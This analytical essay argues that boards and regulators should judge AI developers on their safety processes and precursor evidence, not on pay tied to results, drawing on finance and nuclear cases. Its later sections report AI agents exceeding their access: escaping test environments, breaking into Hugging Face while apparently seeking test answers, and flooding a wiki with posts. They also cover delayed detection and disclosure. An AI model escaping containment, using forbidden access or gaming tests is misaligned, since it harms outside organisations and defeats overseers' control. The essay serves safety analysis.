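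Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters don't reward preparedness because they can't see how bad a disaster would have been without it. But they also found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, and not collective relief such as help with clearing debris. The apparent indifference to prevention may therefore partly be a preference for direct payments. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded prevention that paid them directly.

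Making precautions visible might help. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness projects. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share was 1.9% more favourable to the Democrats, who then held the presidency, in the counties with grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this. Visible precautions can also attract too much money, as they suggest may have happened with airline security after the attacks of September 2001.

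People still disagree about whether the precautions against the year-2000 computer problem were worthwhile. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures.

Defenders of the spending say it worked. Programmers had set the clocks forward on test systems and watched some of them fail, and a few unrepaired faults did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics answer that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent far less, and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already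 corrected.

Both sides may be partly right, since a bank's payment system could have needed urgent repair while thousands of minor programs could have been fixed after they failed. The quiet New Year doesn't show how much of the money was well spent. The records of those tests are better evidence, because they show what the tested systems would have done without the repairs. An AI safety team can keep similar records by attacking a model with its safeguards switched off and then on. The comparison shows what the safeguards stop in a test, but not how many real attackers would have tried.

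### Answering for the process

A board that wants to discount luck can ask its staff to explain how they reached a decision. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, where staff answer for what happened. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in experiments published in 1996 and found that process accountability was better for people's judgement. A likely reason is that having to explain a method gives people a reason to look at more of the evidence, whereas answering only for the result puts them under pressure without teaching them what to do differently.

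Accountability of either kind can also make people defensive. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, finds that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under quite demanding conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, because once they have committed themselves they tend to look for justifications. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about the process more than about any particular outcome. Its views should also be unknown, because people who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

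Later experiments suggest that the advantage of process accountability is narrower. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga report three studies in which people used several clues to make a judgement. Process accountability improved their judgements when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) found no benefit from process accountability.

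Assessing AI risk looks more like the harder task. A model's knowledge of biology is much more dangerous if users can easily get around its refusals, and even more dangerous if thieves can copy the model and remove the refusals. A team that scored these factors separately and added up the scores could explain its method clearly and still badly underestimate the risk. Experimenters in laboratory studies also know the right answers, so they can tell a good process from one that only looks good, which a board reviewing an estimate of catastrophic risk usually can't do.

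Process review becomes box-ticking when staff can complete it with no chance of changing the decision. Suppose two developers each require a safety review before a release. The first developer's team writes down its risk estimate before executives choose a launch date, and an outside reviewer, whose opinion the team doesn't know, questions its assumptions. The second developer has already announced the date, its team knows that the chief executive wants approval, and the team only has to state on a form whether testing took place. Either developer can show its board a completed review. To tell which kind of review it was, the board would need to see when the team wrote its estimate, what finding would have delayed the launch, and whether any past review had changed a release.

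A review of a safety team's decision would also need to check whether the team's standard had changed. NASA's Shuttle reviewers were following a process, but they had come to base their standard for what would pass on earlier successful flights.

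## How pay for good results rewards hidden tail risk

Boards also pay managers bonuses for good results, which gives managers a reason to make their results look good. One way is to take a risk that rarely shows up in the results. Economists have studied this closely in hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds. Hedge fund managers commonly take 1% to 2% of the money they manage each year, plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Many hedge funds keep their trades secret, so their investors see only gains and losses.

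### Copying a skilled manager's returns

In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young showed that a manager with no skill can earn much of the fees meant for skilled managers. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), gives the proof step by step.

Suppose a skilled manager beats safe bonds by 10% every year. A mimic with no skill starts the year with $100 million in bonds. He sells options that each pay the buyer one dollar if the stock market falls below a certain level by a certain day. He sets the level low enough that buyers will pay only 9.1 cents per option, sells 110 million of them, and collects $10 million. If the market falls that far, paying the buyers takes all $110 million in the fund. If it doesn't, he keeps the $10 million and reports that he beat bonds by 10%.

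In Foster and Young's model, the chance of a payout is no higher than the price of the option, so the mimic has at least a 1/1.1, or 90.9%, chance of surviving the year. In general, a manager who inflates a year's return by a factor of x has at least a 1/x chance of surviving it, and the chances multiply from year to year. The mimic therefore has a 62% chance of showing five years of 10% excess returns, and a 38.6% chance of showing ten. On average he adds nothing, since 90.9% of $110 million is $100 million. But until the crash, his record is identical to the skilled manager's, and he doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earned it.

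If bonds pay 5% and the fund starts with $100 million, the skilled manager earns over $80 million in fees in ten years, and the mimic can expect over $40 million. Foster and Young add that it hardly matters to investors whether the mimic is a con artist or sincerely believes he can outsmart the market. Either way, he wants high fees and exposes his clients to the same crash.

### Why later or harsher pay helps only in part

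*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their history of returns alone. The working version examines the usual remedies, including a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This does not stop an unskilled manager who mimics a skilled one from collecting bonuses, because the mimic's fund rises every year until it crashes.

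Postponing the bonus helps more, but less than one might expect. Suppose the mimic gets his 20% only at the end of ten years. He has a 38.6% chance of lasting that long, and if he does, the fake returns will have compounded and the fund will stand at $352 million. His expected bonus is $43.3 million, or about $26 million at today's value, and he also collects the annual management fee. An impatient or nervous manager might still decide against the scheme, though Foster and Young point out that a nervous one could spread the risk by starting several funds with separate bets.

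Requiring managers to invest their own money in their funds doesn't change the ratio of a mimic's expected wealth to a skilled manager's. Managers can also offset their stakes with trades elsewhere.

Any penalty that keeps out a mimic who is indifferent to risk also keeps out the skilled manager. Suppose every manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes within five years. The skilled manager could have invested that money himself and turned it into $16.1 million (leaving out bond interest), so he takes the job only if the fees exceed $6.1 million. The mimic has a 38% chance of losing the deposit and a 62% chance of keeping it and collecting the fees, so he also breaks even at $6.1 million.

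Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers have to make their strategies transparent and give investors verifiable information about risk. An investor who can see a fund's positions can see the options it has sold, although a mimic can disguise them. Foster and Young also note that some measures of investment performance are immune to manipulation, even though pay is not. This is probably because a contract can take back only what the manager has after a crash, whereas a measure's score can fall as far as the crash warrants.

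Managers with real skill may gamble too. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015), fund managers pass up profitable trades for losing ones that make them look more skilled for a while, and the best way to do this is to take on hidden tail risk. Managers are more tempted if they are impatient, or if their skill would earn a high profit on a much larger fund, presumably because a good reputation brings in more money to manage. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts in which the timing of pay depends on the manager's cumulative performance. In an earlier draft, they argued that a manager's future pay must not rise too steeply with her reputation, even if investors then have to overpay some managers who turn out to be unskilled.

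Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual fund managers with explicit performance pay had better subsequent returns, especially when their pay depended on performance over a longer period. But American mutual funds have to publish their holdings, so their managers have less opportunity to hide bets than hedge fund managers do.

### From hedge funds to AI developers

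Suppose developer B skips safeguards that would slow its releases, so its revenue grows 10% a year faster than A's. A board that sees only revenue and a clean record will pay B's managers more. Those managers have a 77% chance of collecting five years of bonuses before any catastrophe, compared with 62% for the mimic. They may sincerely believe the safeguards were unnecessary, but the risk is the same either way, as it was with the fund managers.

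The mimic's exact odds don't apply to B. A mimic who wants an extra 10% has to accept roughly a 9% chance of ruin because the options market prices that risk, but no market prices the risk of skipping a safeguard. B might gain its 10% by adding five percentage points of yearly risk or a thousandth of a point, and nobody could tell which from its revenue. B's revenue also comes from products that customers want, whereas the mimic's excess return is only payment for a risk he has hidden.

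Openness helps less with AI developers than in finance. An analyst who sees a fund's options can look up their prices. An evaluator with full access to B's models, test results and safeguards would know far more than the public, but their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe could still differ from other evaluators' estimates by a factor of ten or more.

Makarov and Plantin's conditions seem to fit AI. A developer that appears to be ahead can attract investors, customers and staff, and it can sell one model to millions of people. That gives it a strong reason to look good early.

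### Paying for years without a loss

A board may care more about making its managers more careful than about finding managers who already are. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010), in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, worked out the best contract for this purpose. In their model, an owner hires a manager whose effort makes large losses less likely. The owner can see the losses but not the effort. The manager can't pay for the losses, so the owner can punish her only by withholding pay she was expecting.

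Under the best contract, the manager starts on probation with no pay, but the value of her promised future pay grows with each period without a loss. Once the promise is large enough, regular payments begin. A loss cuts the promise sharply and puts her back on probation. After several losses, she may have too little promised pay left for the threat of losing it to deter neglect. The owner then shrinks the business, because the manager gains less from neglecting a smaller one. The business may grow only after a long enough period without losses.

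The model also gives the size of the cut. The manager must expect a loss to cost her at least

(her yearly gain from neglecting safety) ÷ (the yearly risk that neglect adds).

If neglect is worth $1 million a year to her and raises the risk from A's 0.1% to B's 5%, she needs at least $20.4 million at stake to deter her. If it raises the risk from 0.1% to only 0.2%, that amount rises to $1 billion. A smaller added risk requires a larger penalty, and very few employees have $1 billion to lose.

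Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares worth about $14 billion, and they have promised to give most of this wealth away, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. A catastrophe could make these shares worthless, which gives the founders a reason to be careful, but a successful launch raises the shares' value. Suppose a release would raise a founder's stake by 10%, to $15.4 billion, but had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that made it worthless. The stake's expected value would be $14.6 billion, so a founder considering only money should go ahead. This calculation leaves out the people who would die, and a developer probably could not pay for harm on that scale.

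The contract can work even though a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose a manager will receive $20 million after ten years if there has been no catastrophe. If she runs the company at B's level of risk, she has a 60% chance of being paid, so the bonus is worth $12 million to her on average. At A's level it is worth $19.8 million. The extra $7.8 million gives her a reason to choose the lower risk, even though the board may never learn which she chose, provided she can tell the two levels apart and is willing to wait. If she is choosing between risks of 0.2% and 0.1% a year, the difference is only about $200,000.

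Much of this contract depends on the company surviving its first large loss. Biais and colleagues explain that the owner shouldn't always dismiss the manager after a loss, because careful managers have losses too. But an AI catastrophe might bankrupt the developer or lead a government to close it, and then the owner couldn't put the manager on a second probation or shrink the business. Fear of losing the promised pay would still deter neglect beforehand, but only up to the amount promised. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the bonus would hardly add to the manager's reasons for avoiding it, because she would also lose her life.

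The rule that growth must wait for a good record holds up better, because it limits the possible harm before the first loss. It is also the part AI developers would find hardest to accept, since it takes centuries without a loss to show that the risk is low. In practice, a board would have to apply the rule to smaller and more frequent losses.

In a later model, from *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents* (Possamaï and Rossato, 2024), the manager divides attention between speeding up the project's growth and making accidents less likely. When the manager is more impatient than the owner, it is never best for the owner to end the contract if accidents are small, but if they are costly, the owner may do better to pay the manager to leave than to keep running the risk. Even accidents costing 2.5% of the project's average value can halve what the project is worth to the owner.

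### What bankers' deferred pay can show

Banks already defer bonuses by paying them over several years, during which they can reduce the unpaid part. They sometimes also claw back bonuses, recovering money they have already paid. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, shortened its deferral periods. Its *PS21/25* (2025) sets a minimum of four years for everyone whose decisions can put a bank at serious risk. Some senior managers had previously waited seven years, and the PRA also abolished a further holding period of six to twelve months on their deferred shares.

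Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, so they defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. They can claw back bonuses for longer than they defer them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the clawback period stays at five years, or seven for senior managers.

One bank or trade body that responded to the consultation wanted a three-year deferral because, it said, most bad outcomes appear by then. The PRA found that banks had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risky decisions within four years but fewer than half within three. The regulator also wanted British banks to compete better for staff, and it accepted that some problems would emerge after the bonuses had been paid. Critics cited in Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods* warned that shorter deferral could weaken accountability unless regulators oversee banks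 well and banks use clawback.

The PRA's figures measure how quickly banks find trouble, not whether deferral makes bankers more careful. They also leave out bad decisions that never caused harm, and those matter most in AI. Deferral helps when harm comes late. If a banker makes loans that borrowers can't repay, most of the damage will appear if the bank waits long enough. But B's managers take a risk that usually causes no harm. After four years, there is still an 81% chance that no catastrophe has happened and they receive their bonuses in full.

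Other parts of the British rules would transfer better to AI developers. Banks can freeze unpaid bonuses while they investigate someone, and the PRA wants them to consider cutting pay for failures of risk management as well as for losses. Banks must also consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain. An AI developer could adopt the same terms and withhold the bonus of an executive who hid a bad test result, or who pressed the safety team to lower its risk estimate, before anyone is hurt. To find out about such conduct, the board would again need to look at records other than results.

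### When the board can count only one of two jobs

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers for test scores, for example, they may spend less time teaching curiosity and clear speech, which the tests don't cover. When the neglected task matters enough, the employer does better to pay a flat salary. Another solution is to give the measurable tasks to one employee, who can earn a bonus, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, who gets a salary.

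At an AI developer, launch dates and revenue are easy to measure. Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, thezvi listed the company's slower third-quarter growth among the ten main points, but nobody could have worked out from the prospectus whether Anthropic's tail risk had gone up or down that quarter. An engineer who gets a bonus for launching on time, and nothing for spending another month looking for flaws, has a reason to stop looking.

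Staffing may reflect this. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and thought that spending on safety roles was tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems. Her headcount is a rough estimate in an opinion column, and a small team can do good work.

Haggerty (2026), in *AI in Incentive Plans*, reports on a review of pay disclosures from about 2,500 American public companies, which found only 58 that included AI in executives' pay. Most of these rewarded adopting AI, building skills or transforming the business. One industrial company based about 5% of its annual incentive plan on the adoption and use of AI, replacing an environmental and social measure. Another made setting guidelines for AI and managing its risks part of an executive's personal goals. Haggerty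 warns that a deployment target can reward a company for rolling out tools that people hardly use. These are mostly companies that buy AI, but a developer's board would have the same trouble with measurement.

### What AI developers pay their leaders for

Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe no safety condition on its executives' pay. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025, including $9.26 million in stock units and $4.03 million in options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: What Indian-origin CFO Krishna Rao and the Amodei siblings earn* (2026). The stock units vest over time and only if the company lists on the stock market. New awards in 2026 to Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026).

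The people who oversee them are paid differently. Under a policy adopted in September 2026, outside directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 in stock, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will be in shares. The chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust gets a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Inside pay packages of 3 Indian-origin executives* (2026). His fee won't rise if Anthropic releases a model sooner. But by thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, so the overseer with the least to gain from faster releases may not make the final decision.

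Boards can attach unusual conditions to pay. According to Mint, SpaceX has promised Elon Musk extra shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars. But a reduction in tail risk is harder to measure than the number of people on Mars.

In May 2024 Microsoft, which develops AI models, said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against its security plans and milestones. This is only a partial precedent for tying pay to AI safety, because the plans concern cybersecurity in general and completing planned work doesn't show how much it reduced the danger. Still, a board can check whether executives fixed known weaknesses on time. Paying them for a low number of incidents would be riskier, because they could earn the bonus by discouraging staff from reporting incidents.

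### Cash or shares for the people who estimate risk

Developers commonly pay safety staff partly in shares. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness, whose job is to reduce harms from its models. Equity is a large part of pay across the company. An analysis summarised by Newser projected that OpenAI's stock-based pay would equal about 46% of its 2025 revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at other large technology firms in the year before they went public.

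Owning shares in the developer gives a risk evaluator a conflict of interest. If she holds $2 million of them and her report would delay a release and lower the share price by 5%, filing it would cost her $100,000. Critics of share-based pay have proposed that developers pay risk evaluators entirely in cash, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate jobs that are hard to measure from jobs that are easy to measure.

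A rich company can afford to pay a small group in cash instead of shares, so the usual objection, that young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash, has little force here. Replacing $600,000 of shares a year with cash for each of a hundred evaluators would cost $60 million a year, and by thezvi's count Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Choosing the hundred is harder. The developer would have to say exactly who estimates risk and who decides on releases, though it should be able to do that however it pays them. Researchers might also hesitate to move into jobs that came without shares.

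A better objection is that owning shares makes an evaluator's warning more convincing. If she calls for a delay that will cost her $100,000, her colleagues have good reason to think she means it. They may also listen more readily to someone paid the same way they are than to someone they see as an outsider. This matters if the main danger is executives ignoring warnings rather than evaluators failing to give them.

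But shares that make an evaluator's warning more credible also make her approval harder to trust. When an evaluator with a large holding approves a release, the board can't tell whether she found little risk or didn't want to lose the money. Most releases go ahead, so a board has to rely on approvals far more often than on warnings. Cash seems the better choice for the few people who estimate the risk or can veto a release, particularly if the developer has to publish or record their objections so that executives can't quietly ignore them. A switch to cash should also deal with shares they already own, since an old holding worth millions could still influence their judgment.

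Other proposals would still pay evaluators for being right. A developer could pay them little until events proved them correct, and then award a very large prize. Few people could afford to take such a job, and an evaluator who correctly put the yearly risk at 0.1% could work her whole career without any event showing whether she was right. Shares that paid out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to decide when that had happened. If the payout came after ten years without a catastrophe, an evaluator at B who had approved everything would have a 60% chance of collecting.

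## Near misses, incidents and substitute measures

Nuclear engineers can learn about a plant's risk from precursors, or near misses, without waiting for a reactor core to melt. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, set up a programme to analyse precursors, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

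### From near miss to yearly risk

The method multiplies how often an event happens by the chance that it would have led to disaster. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two versions of that chance. If a plant loses its outside power supply, for example, NRC staff estimate the probability of core damage given that loss and whatever else failed. If a backup pump was broken for a month but never needed, they estimate how much this raised the probability of core damage during that month. They count an event as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million.

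Suppose an AI developer's models escape their test environments four times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 500 chance of ending in catastrophe. The yearly risk is 4 × 1/500, or 0.8%.

The 1 in 500 might come from three remaining barriers. Suppose the monitoring system has a 1 in 5 chance of missing the escape, staff have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to stop the model in time, and the outside computers it reaches have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to prevent catastrophic harm. Multiplying these gives 1 in 500 if the barriers fail independently. If the outside computers would always fail when the staff did, the chance is 1 in 50 and the yearly risk is about 8%.

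The same four events could belong to either A or B. They would produce A's 0.1% a year if each had a 1 in 4,000 chance of escalating, and B's 5% if each had a 1 in 80 chance. The chance of escalation is much more uncertain than the count. An estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, whereas four events in one year are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of about one to ten a year.

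Reactor analysts have an advantage here, because pumps and valves of similar design have run for decades at many plants and engineers have counted how often they fail. AI developers replace their models and safeguards too often to build up such records. A capable model that gets past one safeguard may also do something close to looking for a way around the next, which has no equivalent in pump failures. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI advised organisations to use several independent controls and never to assume that any one of them is fully robust.

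The National Academy of Engineering explains that the American programme mainly aimed to measure the combined risk from all operating plants, not the risk from each one. Anyone judging a single AI developer has far fewer events to work with. Some disasters may also have no precursors. If a terrorist got the help he needed from a model on the first serious attempt, there would be no earlier near miss to analyse.

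### Injury rates at BP and Transocean

Most companies use simpler substitutes for disaster risk, and in the oil industry the usual one was the injury rate. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, accepted that injury rates at BP's American refineries had really been improving. But in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, it criticized BP because it had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance".

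Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals. Most injuries have other causes, such as slips and falls, so a refinery can reduce its injuries with better handrails while its pipes corrode. Near misses gave BP better evidence about process safety, but according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, the panel's report alleged that the company had failed to learn from them at all five of its American refineries.

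Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The explosion killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. The following spring, the company told shareholders that, by its statistical measures, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) called this the corporate public relations blunder of the year.

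The claim was correct by the company's own measures, which Transocean (2011) explained in a letter to the American securities regulator. Safety determined a quarter of executives' target bonuses, and the company scored it on two equally weighted measures. One was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches. The rate for 2010 was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73 but better than the year before.

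The other measure was meant to catch near misses. Managers gave each incident a value for how bad it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The company added up the values and divided the total by hours worked. The result was 35.4 against a target of 38, an improvement of about 15% on 2009. But a possible death counted only ten times as much as an injury that needed medical treatment, and the published scale had no higher value for an event that could kill a whole crew. The managers responsible for a rig also scored its incidents, though the company reviewed their scores.

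Together the measures produced a safety bonus of 115% of target. Transocean's chief executive recommended paying nothing for the injury rate, and the pay committee agreed, which cut the safety bonus to 67.4% of target. The executives later gave their safety bonuses, worth $250,000, to the victims' families, according to SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families* (2011).

The committee had also overruled its formula twice before. In 2008 it paid no bonuses for safety after several deaths, and in 2009 it cancelled the executives' entire cash bonuses after deaths in four regions. Both times it corrected for a bad measure only after people had died. An AI developer's board that relied on a similar formula would have no deaths to prompt such a correction before a catastrophe.

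### A reactor with good ratings

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, also looked safe by its published performance indicators, which had been green. The NRC rates the seriousness of events and conditions from green through white and yellow to red. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. At the deepest point, only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure water.

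GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by the American congressional watchdog, called the corrosion found on the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002 the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had allowed the plant to delay shutting down for the inspection that revealed the corrosion.

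The NRC later estimated that the damage had raised the plant's probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000 over a year. That increase was 6,000 times the threshold for a precursor and 120 times the yearly risk that the Reactor Safety Study had predicted for an average plant. The indicators stayed green while the lid corroded because they tracked measures such as unplanned shutdowns and the availability of safety equipment, and none measured the lid's thickness.

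*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* presents a task force's conclusions that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to include known or available information in its assessments. GAO recommended that the NRC also find ways to assess each plant's safety culture, including indicators of patterns in the plant's performance. Such assessments might identify an owner who ignores leaks, but safety culture is harder to measure than shutdowns.

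Ratings can also determine which events analysts examine. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, a green rating was enough to drop an event from precursor analysis, and only 52 candidates, or 11.4%, passed the first two screening tests in fiscal year 2013. Some screening is unavoidable, but if the initial rating is wrong, analysts may never calculate the probability that would have exposed the error.

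### The July break-in as a precursor

The AI incident with the most detailed public record happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well released and unreleased models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to show their full ability. The models ran as agents, which take a series of actions by themselves. They escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the test.

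OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report let readers compare what OpenAI knew with what it did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices unauthorised messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
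| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

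OpenAI went public quickly, a day after making the connection, but eight weeks after the first internal sighting. It published its full account of the earlier signs only on 26 August. OpenAI also discovered its own role partly by chance. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them during its own investigation.

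Some of the flaws that the agents exploited were previously unknown, and a careful developer could have missed them. OpenAI's response to the alerts is better evidence about its precautions. The company had seen agents misuse the same internal service before, but the leaders handling the 5 July response didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

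The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested the claim, and people who know an attack happened tend to think it was easy to foresee. The dated alerts are harder to dismiss as hindsight, because they would have been just as troubling if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

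OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their review was limited to the period from 7 to 13 July. The decisions most useful for judging the company's precautions were made in May, June and the first week of July, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

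An analyst treating the break-in as a precursor would ask what else would have had to go wrong for it to become a catastrophe. The agents gained extensive access, but Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets related to hacking tests. They seem to have done so little damage mainly because they were looking for test answers. OpenAI's isolation had failed, and OpenAI didn't stop the tests until six days after the break-in ended. Agents trying to cause damage could have done much more with the same access.

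OpenAI designed a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used with it in ChatGPT. This is a good reason to think that the released product is less dangerous than the model in the July test. It is less reassuring about the next internal test if OpenAI again removes those safeguards.

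### The incidents that others found

After the July case, another came to light in September, when outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had never disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

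The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, and that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases of sensitive health information, which appear to include Australia's Medicare portal.

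OpenAI may have become faster at detecting such incidents. On 20 September, after it had strengthened its defences, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with days or weeks in earlier cases, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public may therefore have waited more than three months to hear of the earliest breach. Meta and Google disclosed breaches too. By mid-October, agents from major developers had escaped their test environments in more than 100 incidents, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that relays a Fortune report.

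The precursor formula can't turn such counts into a reliable probability of catastrophe, because nobody has published a defensible estimate of how likely each event was to lead to one. If that chance were 1 in 500, eighty events would mean about a 15% chance of at least one catastrophe. If it were 1 in 100,000, the figure would be 0.08%. The events also differ greatly in seriousness, and many may share a cause, such as one badly trained model or one weak internal service.

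Evidence about a developer's habits may be more useful than a count of its incidents. In November, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned executives and the board about security weaknesses, including poor checks on some software tools, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The report relied on five unnamed people, and OpenAI says separate systems with restricted access protect its most sensitive projects. If the account is right, staff gave the board information about risk that an incident count would not have included.

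### Why a high count can be a good sign

The number of incidents that a developer reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = events × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose developer A has 20 escapes in a year, detects 90% of them and discloses all those it detects. It reports 18. Developer B has 200 escapes, detects 10% and discloses a quarter of those, so it reports five. A judge who ranked them by reported incidents would rate B as safer, although it had ten times as many escapes.

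Both shares can change quickly. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past model runs with better detection methods. A search like that finds old incidents, so a developer's incident count can jump in a year when its models behave no worse. More testing also raises the count. Dividing by the number of tests helps a little, but a developer could then improve its rate by running thousands of tests in which nothing is likely to go wrong.

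The count also depends on what a developer regards as an incident. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September that promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI keeps that promise and its rivals report only clear breaches, its record will look worse than theirs. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* says OpenAI's spokesman has complained that California is singling the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. That doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings, but it is a fair objection to treating its 80 incidents as evidence that it is more dangerous than a developer that has admitted to five.

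### Reporting without punishment

Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to encourage people to report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names before it shares the report, and the FAA generally waives any fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it to avoid a penalty.

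NASA warns against using the number of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are useful for learning what goes wrong, but not for ranking airlines.

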